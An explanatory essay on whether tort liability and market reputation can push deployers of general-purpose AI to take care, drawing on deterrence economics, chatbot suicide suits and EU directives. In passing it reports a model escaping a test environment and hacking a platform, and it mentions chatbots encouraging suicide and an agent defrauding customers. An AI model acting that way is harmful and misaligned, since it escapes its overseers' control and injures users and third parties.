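# Can tort liability and reputation alone discipline deployers of general-purpose AI?

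## The question, and how liability and reputation are meant to produce care

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for money, even if the two never had a contract. It applies to almost every risky activity unless legislators have made an exception, so it covers harm from AI as well as car crashes, falling trees and botched operations. Separately, a company whose product hurts people may lose customers because of the damage to its reputation, whether or not anyone sues. Both give companies a financial reason to prevent harm. The question is whether that reason is strong enough when no AI-specific legislation prescribes particular precautions. This is a question about incentives more than about fairness or compensation, and economists have a fairly exact way of posing it.

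General-purpose AI means a model or system that can do many kinds of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts these with narrow models, which may drive a car or diagnose a disease but not both. A general-purpose model can write software, answer customers' questions, and act as an agent that forms plans and carries them out on a computer. The company that trains it therefore cannot foresee everything people will do with it, which makes precautions and lawsuits harder to plan for than with a single-purpose product such as a toaster.

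### Who is involved, and what "alone" means

Suppose an online shop sells camping stoves and puts a support bot on its website. The shop pays an AI company for access to its model, then adds product manuals and a page of instructions. A customer asks how to clear a blocked valve, the bot gives the wrong steps, and the stove flares up, burning the customer and damaging the flat next door.

The AI company that trained the model is the developer. The shop is the deployer, the party that puts the model to use or offers it to others. The customer is a user, and the neighbour is a bystander, who suffers what lawyers call third-party harm. A developer that runs its own chatbot or agents is also a deployer, so deployers range from a shop with six employees to some of the richest companies in the world. The neighbour did not choose the bot or see its answer, and if she was never going to buy a stove,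 she cannot punish the shop by buying one elsewhere.

"Alone" means without statutes written specifically for AI, which might require testing a model before release or obtaining a licence. Some such statutes already exist, but setting them aside isolates what liability and reputation can do. The common law of torts (rules that judges have built up case by case), product liability codes, consumer protection law, insurance law and safety rules for products such as gas stoves all remain. Industry standards also keep some legal force, because courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and customary good practice as strong evidence of carelessness, even where no legislature has made those standards compulsory (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024).

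### What an injured person has to prove

Negligence, the most general tort, is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must establish all four of its elements, which are duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is usually easy to establish when someone has suffered physical injury or damage to property. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a duty of reasonable care that a company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty does not come from a contract, so the neighbour can rely on it as much as the customer can. Breach is the failure to take that care, which here might be the shop letting the bot give advice about gas without anyone checking a sample of its answers. Causation requires that the breach was a but-for cause, meaning that the fire would not have happened without it, and courts also refuse recovery for injuries they regard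 as unforeseeable. The damage in this case is the burnt wall.

Strict liability removes breach from that list, so the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Much of the theory of how such rules affect behaviour comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as one that courts reserve mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products, lies between the two. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, list manufacturing defects, defective designs and failures to warn as its three grounds. Van der Merwe and colleagues think product liability, though often called strict, is more accurately described as a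 mixture of strict liability and something close to negligence, in proportions that vary by US state.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

In the economic model, a company takes a precaution if the precaution costs less than the liability and lost business it avoids. In Shavell's notation, *x* is what the company spends on care, *h* is the harm if an accident happens, and *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, though each further dollar reduces it by less. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, the money spent on care plus the expected harm. The best level of care, *x\**, minimizes that sum. Beyond it, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

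Under strict liability the company pays *h* whenever an accident occurs, so its own costs are also *x + p(x)h*, and it picks *x\** out of self-interest. Under negligence it also picks *x\**, provided the court sets the standard of due care there. If it spends less, it has to pay for the harm, and if it spends more, it gains nothing, since it already escapes liability at *x\**. A judge applying strict liability needs to know only how large the harm was, but one applying negligence must also work out the best level of care and find out what the company actually did, and neither is easy with a new kind of software.

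In an invented example, a company runs an AI agent that can move money between its customers' bank accounts. Each year there is a 5% chance that the agent will go wrong and cause $100 million of harm. A monitoring system costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 2%. Expected harm would fall by $3 million a year, from $5 million to $2 million. That is more than the system costs, so society is better off if the company buys it. The company will buy it if it has to pay for all the harm.

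Suppose instead that the company pays for only half of such harm, perhaps because half the victims never discover what happened to their money. The system still prevents $3 million of expected harm, but it now saves the company only $1.5 million. Because the system costs $2 million, the company declines it, even though it means no harm and has calculated correctly. With these figures, the precaution loses the company money whenever victims recover less than two thirds of the harm.

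| Situation (strict liability) | Company's expected yearly cost without the system | With the system | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for all the harm | $5.0 million | $4.0 million | Buys |
| It pays for half the harm | $2.5 million | $3.0 million | Declines |
| It pays half the time, at double damages | $5.0 million | $4.0 million | Buys |
| It pays for half, and each accident also costs it $20 million in lost profit | $3.5 million | $3.4 million | Buys |

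The case with double damages follows Shavell's general rule. If an injurer who ought to pay *h* will be made to pay only with probability *q*, a court can restore the incentive by setting damages at *h/q*. Here that is $100 million divided by one half, or $200 million. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply the same reasoning to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter. They argue that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In Shavell's example, a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay extra, but a firm that causes harm in plain view should not.

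The rule is difficult to apply. Courts award punitive damages when a defendant's conduct falls far short of what is appropriate, so they may not award them for an ordinary lapse, even one that is hard to detect. Courts would also need an estimate of *q*, which depends on how many injuries never came to light. If the company is unsure what a court will count as negligent, larger awards may lead it to spend too much on care. The rule also does nothing when half the liability goes unpaid because the company has run out of money. A firm with $50 million cannot pay a $100 million judgment, and doubling the judgment to $200 million gets the victims no more.

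The table assumes strict liability. Negligence can give the company a stronger incentive to take care, even if claims are still only half paid. Suppose a court would consider it negligent to operate without the monitoring system and would hold the company liable for every accident that followed. Operating without the system would then cost an average of $2.5 million a year. The company would buy the system, because it costs $2 million and removes all liability, even for accidents that still happen. Shavell shows more generally that under negligence, damages can fall somewhat short of the harm and still give enough incentive to take care.

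The company's decision depends largely on how courts treat causation. If a victim must show that the missing system would have prevented this particular accident, the company is liable for only three in five accidents. Its expected liability for going without the system drops to $1.5 million, and it again chooses to go without. Shavell uses a broader measure of causation, mainly because courts often lack the information to apply this narrower one. But the but-for test in a negligence suit is the narrower measure, so the $1.5 million figure deserves at least as much weight as the higher one.

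These results depend on idealized assumptions, which Trout (2025) spells out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*: nobody has insurance, everyone is rational and fully informed, markets have no other failures, and the courts work as intended. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, then lists factors that can move a firm's care away from the efficient level, including too few assets to pay, a race for market share, overconfidence among founders, and the hope of a government bailout. The model is still useful, and these factors help identify which of its inputs to distrust.

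### Where reputation enters

Lost business goes into the same calculation as damages. Suppose each accident with the banking agent also drives away customers worth $20 million in profit. Expected losses then rise by $1 million a year without the monitoring system, but by only $400,000 with it. The $600,000 difference is just enough to make the system worthwhile, as the last line of the table shows, and any lost profit above roughly $17 million per accident would have the same effect. Reputation can therefore make up for a weak threat of suit, and customers do not have to prove breach or causation before they leave.

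Reputation makes firms careful only if customers can tell which firms are riskier. Shavell models a market with no liability. If customers can see how risky each firm's product is, they compare "full prices", meaning the price plus the loss they expect to suffer, and the firm that takes the right amount of care wins their business, so liability is unnecessary. If customers know only the average risk across the industry, a careful firm cannot charge more for its care, and in the model every firm spends nothing on it. People choosing among chatbots are probably closer to the second situation, though a widely reported accident can move them toward the first.

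This mechanism does little or nothing to protect the neighbour with the burnt wall. Polinsky and Shavell give the examples of fishermen harmed by an oil spill and homeowners injured when a chemical factory explodes. These victims were never customers, so market forces do not penalise the firm for hurting them. For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability to strangers is stronger than the case for product liability, whose value they doubt for many widely sold goods. Those doubts also depend on market forces and safety regulation together already making the goods fairly safe. Without AI statutes, much of the regulation that argument relies on is missing for AI products.

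### How carefully, and how much

So far the model has covered the care level, which is how carefully a company does something. A company also chooses its activity level, which is how much of it to do. A driver chooses how fast to drive and how many miles to cover, and a deployer chooses how well to monitor its agent and how many customers' accounts to give it access to.

Negligence does little to limit how much of a risky activity a company does. Suppose the company's banking agent brings in $3 million a year before the cost of monitoring. Once the company buys the $2 million monitoring system, it meets the court's standard of care and owes nothing for the remaining accidents. It keeps $1 million a year, so it continues the service. But those accidents still cause victims $2 million of expected harm a year, so the service loses $1 million once that harm is counted. Under strict liability,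 the company would have to pay the $2 million and would cut back or withdraw the service. Shavell extends the point to any behaviour that a court cannot observe or judge, such as how often a driver glances in the mirror. For a deployer, it might be how attentively staff read the bot's transcripts.

That looks like a strong argument for strict liability, and Shavell (2018) makes it. Courts impose strict liability only where an activity is uncommon and remains highly dangerous despite reasonable care. Shavell calls the requirement that the activity be uncommon a serious mistake, because it exempts every dangerous activity that many people engage in. Under this requirement, the more widely companies deploy a risky kind of AI agent, the weaker the argument for holding them strictly liable for it.

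Ramakrishnan still defends negligence, partly because it is more sensitive to benefits that a company creates but cannot charge for. In the banking example, if customers get $2 million a year in value from the agent beyond what they pay, the service is worth $5 million against total costs of $4 million, but strict liability would shut it down. Which of the two errors is worse depends on whether the benefits a company isn't paid for exceed the harms it doesn't pay for in a particular deployment, and nobody has good figures for either.

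### Liability compared with safety regulation

The main alternative to suing after harm occurs is to set safety requirements in advance. Shavell compared the two approaches in a pair of 1984 papers, one verbal and one mathematical. The verbal paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations that determine which approach is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

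Liability has the advantage when the company knows more than the regulator, because it lets the company choose its own precautions. Regulation has the advantage when the injurer cannot pay or victims are unlikely to sue, because a safety requirement applies before any harm occurs and does not depend on victims suing and collecting damages. Administrative costs favour one system over the other less clearly. Courts spend money only after harm has occurred, while inspectors must be paid even when there is none. But lawsuits are expensive: Polinsky and Shavell report that for every dollar victims of product accidents receive through liability, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

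*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally advantageous. In the model, each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how potential harm is distributed across companies. The regulator must therefore set one standard for all, based on the average risk, so low-risk companies take too much care and high-risk companies too little. Under liability, each company adjusts its care to its own risk but still takes too little, because it considers only what it expects to pay. That amount is the chance of being sued multiplied by the harm or the company's total assets, whichever is smaller.

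The working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), illustrates this with a numerical example. Companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally likely. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone does better than regulation alone, and combining the two does better still. The best standard in the combination is only $70, and it affects only the few companies that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the prospect of a suit already leads the others to spend more. If companies have $60,000 in assets and victims sue 50% of the time, regulation alone does better than liability alone, the best standard in the combination rises to $86.12, and adding liability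 changes no company's behaviour.

Using liability and regulation together is therefore best over a wide middle range, where the threat of suit is weaker than it should be but still strong enough to influence the riskier companies. In the basic model, liability alone is best only if victims always sue and every company can pay for the worst harm it might do, which is a demanding condition for any industry. However, the model favours regulation by assuming that officials set the best standard their information allows, while Shavell notes that interest groups influence real regulation. The model also leaves out the costs of running each system, and Shavell thinks including them would favour liability.

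Shavell sorts familiar risks by these considerations. Liability suits the case of someone felling a tree onto a neighbour's garage, because the owner knows the tree better than any official could, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and the owner can afford the damages. Dam collapses, hotel fires and exposure to carcinogens call for regulation, because the losses can exceed what the responsible party owns or, with carcinogens, because victims struggle to trace the source. The camping-stove fire looks much more like the felled tree, since the customer knows which bot gave the advice and the shop or its insurer can probably pay for one flat.

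Other harms from general-purpose AI look more like the carcinogen or the dam. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a thief using an AI system to steal the bank login of someone who may never learn that AI was involved. They also imagine a computer worm that escapes from a developer's tests and spreads to millions of machines. They think tort can usefully complement regulation but can't adequately replace it, and they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. But they expect AI companies to understand the technology much better than their regulators do, which favours liability in Shavell's scheme. The same model may be behind both the stove shop's bot and the worm, so a conclusion about one deployment need not hold for another.

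## What a court can hold an AI company liable for

Software makers have rarely paid damages in tort. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, gives several reasons in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Tort law deals mainly with physical injury, and plaintiffs struggle to show that something as intangible as code caused one. Lawyers have never agreed on what counts as reasonable care in writing software, so courts have little basis for judging whether a developer was negligent. Customers also have to accept terms of service in which the developer disclaims all liability. American courts stopped honouring such disclaimers for physical products in the mid-twentieth century, but they mostly still honour them for software.

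These obstacles do not make AI companies immune. Ball stresses that no American statute exempts software as such from tort, so judges could hold AI companies liable without new legislation, and he thinks they quite possibly will. Although the disclaimers remain, the other obstacles look smaller for a chatbot than for a spreadsheet. Bereaved families now blame chatbots for deaths, which are clearly physical harms, and the industry's emerging safety practices are starting to supply the missing standard of care.

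### Negligence when the developer has the evidence

For physical injury and property damage, an AI company's duty of care is seriously in doubt mainly when someone else misused the model. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts today tend to excuse a defendant that could not have foreseen the misuse, but AI companies that publicly warn of misuse will have trouble claiming they could not foresee it. However, judges interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly to reach results they think fair, and some have shielded gun makers from liability even for misuse that anyone could foresee. States may well disagree about the liability of AI companies, as they have about that of gun makers.

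Ramakrishnan cites two precedents that show how much the duty to prevent harm by others can vary. Car dealers have no duty to check that a buyer holds a valid driving licence, but the Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that anyone who keeps anthrax must guard against a thief who would kill people with it. A model that sends e-mails efficiently is more like the car, even if a scammer uses it, while a model that can design pathogens is more like the anthrax.

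Breach is harder for the plaintiff to prove, because the test results, the internal warnings and the people who can explain them are all at the company. The plaintiff's lawyers can demand documents in discovery, the pre-trial stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, and then pay experts to interpret them. The lawyers do not have to explain what happened inside the model. Ramakrishnan compares this to suits over careless supervision of employees, in which courts look at training and accident rates and do not examine the employee's brain. In one of the first suits against OpenAI, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a single week to launch before Google. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. A jury can decide who is right without knowing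 how a neural network works.

Getting to the jury is expensive, though, and that weakens deterrence. In a hypothetical case, a family has an even chance of winning $600,000, so its claim is worth $300,000 before costs. Running the case costs $100,000, and proving breach, with experts and months of document review, costs another $250,000. The family would lose $50,000 on average by suing, so no lawyer takes the case and the company pays nothing. Without the cost of proving breach, the family would gain $200,000 on average, and the company would face an average loss of $300,000 plus its own legal fees.

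### Letting the malfunction speak for itself

Ramakrishnan wants courts to lift that burden in the worst cases. He builds on the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the passer-by does not have to find out who dropped it, because barrels seldom fall unless someone was careless. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury with no other evidence of breach. The jury could still find for either side. In a more aggressive version, the company would lose unless it persuaded the jury that it had taken reasonable care. In both versions, the plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused the injury.

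Much then depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests asking whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, violated a clear expectation of safety in society, or went against the developer's specific intentions. He would also let courts start without a definition, as they did with "defect" in the early product cases.

His examples are more helpful than the tests. A chatbot that urges a troubled user to kill himself has malfunctioned, but one that tells a lawyer researching AI liability the heights of nearby bridges has not, even if the lawyer then jumps from one. A medical chatbot has malfunctioned if it makes up plainly false information, but not if it offers a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. The camping-stove bot is a borderline case. No safe product tells people to open a gas valve next to a flame, but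 if the bot was following an ambiguous line in the manual, its error looks more like the plausible wrong diagnosis.

One drawback of the doctrine is that it would give plaintiffs less reason to investigate a company's conduct. When plaintiffs must prove carelessness, they bring internal documents into the open, and the publicity can hurt a company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan accepts this point but thinks it unfair to make an injured person with a good claim bear the burden of research that benefits everyone else. He expects plaintiffs to keep investigating anyway, because evidence of egregious conduct raises punitive damages. His proposed doctrine is not current law, but judges could adopt it without new legislation.

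### Lost money and distress

The duty of care covers financial and emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, and Ramakrishnan argues that AI creates a gap as a result. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversation and leaves the child severely distressed but physically unharmed. If a human salesman or an adult stranger had done this, the victim could sue them for an intentional tort. But nobody can sue a model, and the developer meant no harm, so the victim may have no tort claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan calls this the remedial black-hole problem and would solve it by widening the duty, so that developers must take reasonable care not to release agents that do what criminal law and the intentional torts forbid people to do.

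The gap matters a great deal for agents that handle money. When the banking agent from the earlier example empties an account, the victim loses only money. A negligence claim may fail at the first step, and the victim would have to rely on banking law and a contract that the company drafted. If the law excludes financial loss, the company could easily pay for too little of the harm to make its monitoring system worth buying. Courts make exceptions, notably for careless statements that someone relies on.

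### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability can spare plaintiffs some of the work of proving carelessness. Under a standard California jury instruction on design defects, once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But as Ball explains, an influential 1998 restatement of American product law has courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, much as they would in a negligence case.

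Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a California state court held that social media platforms are not products, while a federal judge in California held that some of their features are.

The first ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become attached to a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented personalities. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her case. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

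The court treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in it, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. It also held that the defendants owed a duty of care because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. It threw out her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because it did not find the company's conduct outrageous.

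*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) calls the line between the app and its content illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection is strongest for the most important claims, such as the complaint that the model encouraged a suicidal boy, because the design is hard to separate from the words. It is weaker for age checks, which are easy to separate from conversation. On a narrow reading of *Garcia*, the complaint about encouragement would have to proceed in negligence. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested the ruling, and it does not bind other courts.

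Even a firm rule that models are products would not cover every case, because product liability applies only to selling or distributing something. Ramakrishnan lists cases that fall outside it. An insider may steal a poorly guarded model, or a developer may hand a copy to a tester whose staff include a criminal. A developer may also give a model away with no commercial motive, or use it only within the company. An example of internal use causing harm came in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without a sale or distribution, the victim has to rely on negligence.

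The product framework also fits badly when the fault lies in what employees did. If a developer's staff overlook signs that a customer is using the model to plan an attack, it makes little sense to ask a jury whether the model should have been designed differently.

### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment, which limits the power of American courts to award damages for speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* sets out the company's argument that courts had consistently dismissed suits blaming media and technology companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide, and that users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. The judge let the company invoke its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong,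 because speech is stringing words together, and that the open question is who the speaker is.

The free-speech group FIRE notes on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The settlement then ended the case, so the defence has failed once, provisionally, and other companies can still raise it.

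Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for content from other people, and it has blocked many suits against social media companies. Chatbot developers have more trouble using it because their own models write the answers. Courts had begun to narrow the protection before chatbots became popular. In 2021, a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that showed how fast a user was travelling, because the complaint concerned Snap's own design rather than users' posts. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The defence is probably stronger where a chatbot only repeats a passage someone else wrote, as an AI search tool might.

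### The two European directives

The European Union has settled by legislation that software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products generally, applies to embedded and standalone software, including software as a service and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). The directive entered into force in December 2024, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). It applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that day (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*), so in early December 2026 no victim can yet rely on it. Lawyers will probably argue about whether it covers chatbots that were on sale before the deadline and have been updated since.

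Under the directive, the victim has to prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible. They must presume a defect if the company fails to comply, or if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. This last presumption resembles the more aggressive version of Ramakrishnan's doctrine, because the company then has to rebut it.

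The directive does little about lost money. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries the agent causes to people, but not for money the agent loses. A European victim of the banking agent would have to rely on contract or national rules on fault.

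In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, to make claims under those national rules easier. It would have given victims better access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

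The argument over it has since revived. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability act. A leading centre-right member answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. That answer misses part of the complaint, because the AI Act imposes duties on companies without itself entitling victims to compensation. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed interest to recent incidents with AI agents. These include harm during testing, which the product directive would not cover because the company has not yet put anything on the market.

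### Whether a careful developer should pay

In most suits, the plaintiff can point to something the company might have done better. But in a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that some failures of frontier models come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. If no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm, Weil thinks a company sued for negligence would escape liability, because the court would not treat the decision to release the model as a failure of care. He wants courts to classify this kind of AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity and hold developers strictly liable.

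Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it negligent to undertake an activity at all. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a stray cricket ball, one judge wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground where they can't play without creating a substantial risk. Courts do leave some choices alone, such as driving the scenic route to the grocery store, because social norms permit them. Ramakrishnan sees no such norm for releasing a model that may do serious harm in ways its maker can't predict. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling the harm impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

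The precedents are better evidence than the pleadings, because the early suits mostly concern chatbots and vulnerable users. The companies knew about that danger, so the defence Weil has in mind would hardly have applied. The drug case does counter his doctrinal argument, but it is less clear what a court would do with a useful model. A drug that is too harmful for every patient has no benefits worth weighing, whereas a general-purpose model may have millions of satisfied users.

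A jury would have to weigh the benefits of the whole release against its remaining risks. In the banking example, the remaining harm turns a profitable service into a net loss, so a jury that did this could find it negligent to offer the service at all. Shavell doubts that courts can judge activity levels in this way. Ramakrishnan says that courts regularly decide whether a product is too dangerous to sell. But courts can rely on clinical trials when they judge drugs, and no comparable evidence exists for failures that nobody can predict.

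Ramakrishnan's larger objection to strict liability is that it suppresses benefits a developer cannot charge for, and this applies even to single answers. For example, a user might ask about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer is liable every time someone uses the answer to hurt himself, it has reason to train the model to refuse far more often than is good for people. Making the developer liable only when answering was unjustified would align its interests with the public's. Strict liability could also push companies away from consumer chatbots, whose users include people in distress, and toward business customers.

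The traditional answer, given by an English judge in 1880, is that the owner of a dangerous machine should stop using it if it does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does. Shavell and Weil refine this by proposing to make companies pay for the harm and to subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not resolve the medicine question, because the developer would get the money whether or not its model answered. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would help, and he doubts that any legislature will enact one soon or that officials could run it well. His argument is persuasive about what a model should say but weaker about whether to release one at all, since an ordinary grant or tax credit could encourage release.

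A narrower rule would confine strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan objects that capabilities lie on a continuum, so it is not obvious where to draw the line. A model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own is alarming, but a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code is also useful to defenders. Existing doctrine is another obstacle, since courts have generally applied this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them.

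The two positions are closer in practice than their labels suggest. Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for egregious behaviour, such as confirming a psychotic user's delusions, because that behaviour is strong evidence of carelessness. The positions differ on who bears the loss when a careful, justified release still hurts someone. Weil would have the developer pay, while under negligence the victim bears it.

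### One loss, followed down the supply chain

If the stove fire does $60,000 of damage to the neighbour's flat, she would sue the shop first, and the shop cannot simply blame its chatbot. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements, but the tribunal held that it was responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. That tort covers purely financial loss when someone reasonably relies on a careless statement, so Moffatt had a remedy. The decision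 does not bind other courts, but few businesses would want to repeat Air Canada's argument.

After paying the neighbour, the shop tries to recover the money from the company that supplied the model. Their contract will usually offer the model "as is" and often limits the supplier's liability to roughly the fees the customer has paid. If the shop paid $1,200 over the year, it might recover only that much of its $60,000. The contract may also contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. American courts generally enforce such clauses between businesses.

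An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, could shift more of the cost back to the developer. Ball notes that cloud computing companies routinely indemnify low-risk uses of their services, and he imagines AI companies giving a florist generous terms and a hospital stricter ones. But the best-known indemnities from AI developers cover copyright claims, not losses from a fire. Some contracts instead require the business customer to indemnify the developer.

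Deployers also use contracts to shift losses onto their own customers. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client. This may be sensible between a bank and a large corporate client, since they can bargain over who is better placed to prevent the loss, but a shop with six employees cannot bargain. The shop can check a sample of the bot's answers or stop it from discussing gas, but it cannot retrain the model. The developer could fix the fault for every shop at once, yet it bears almost none of the loss under such a contract.

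The neighbour signed none of these contracts, so the disclaimers and the arbitration clause do not bind her, and she can sue the developer directly. But courts have been reluctant to hold the maker of a sound component liable for a defective product that another company built with it, partly because the maker could hardly insure against every possible use. Ramakrishnan argues similarly that if a university carelessly adapts a developer's model for medical diagnosis, the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness.

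In *Garcia*, the court let the plaintiff pursue Google as a component maker because she alleged that the underlying model originated at Google, that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app, and that this integration made the app defective. Goldman worries that any company supplying a model for other people's apps could now be strictly liable for the results. But Google's alleged involvement was unusually deep, and a developer that only sells access to its model has a better defence. The EU's new directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the final product, and neither can contract out of its liability to the victim.

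Sometimes a court can't hold the developer liable. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer may have no record of who did so. Ramakrishnan thinks American product liability arguably applies if the developer released the model for commercial advantage and almost certainly doesn't otherwise, though negligence could still apply. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into its own product is liable for the defects.

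An American plaintiff suing a foreign developer needs a court with jurisdiction over the company and, if its assets are abroad, a foreign court willing to enforce the judgment. The EU directive lets victims claim instead against an importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU, if there is one. If the stove shop had downloaded a free model from a laboratory overseas, the neighbour would in practice have only the shop to sue.

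## Proving who caused the harm

A careless AI company owes damages only for injuries that its carelessness caused, and the plaintiff must show that this link is more likely than not. This is fairly easy to show for the camping-stove fire, because the customer has the bot's message with the wrong steps on his phone and the stove flared up a minute later. Causation is harder to prove for many other harms, because there is no such message, because somebody read the message and then made a free decision, or because nobody can tell which of a thousand people the product hurt.

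### The breach and the model are different causes

Suppose a developer skips a round of safety tests to meet a launch date, and its model later tells a user to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas, which injures her. The model's answer plainly caused the injury. But the careless act was skipping the tests, so the user has to show that running them would have prevented the injury. Legal scholars call this requirement tortious-aspect causation. Weil thinks it will make it hard to hold AI developers liable for negligence, because nobody can trace a bad answer back through a neural network to a missing test.

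The plaintiff has to deal with the opacity of the network and also prove what people would have done if the model had been tested. Suppose the tests had a 60% chance of revealing the fault, and a company in a hurry had a 70% chance of fixing it after seeing the result. The chance that testing would have prevented the injury is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Because this is below 50%, the plaintiff loses even if the jury is certain that the company was careless and that the model hurt her.

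Courts have dealt with a similar problem in suits over missing warnings. An injured person can seldom prove that she would have read and obeyed a label that wasn't there. Under the "heeding presumption", courts assume that she would have, and Ramakrishnan explains that this lets her reach a jury with fairly weak evidence. The presumption doesn't automatically apply to skipped AI tests, because it concerns how a user would have responded to a warning, not how a company would have responded to a test result. Still, there is a good case for extending it, because a company that wanted to rebut it would have to tell the jury that it would have launched despite a bad result. In the example, presuming that the company would have fixed the fault raises the 42% to 60%, so the plaintiff wins.

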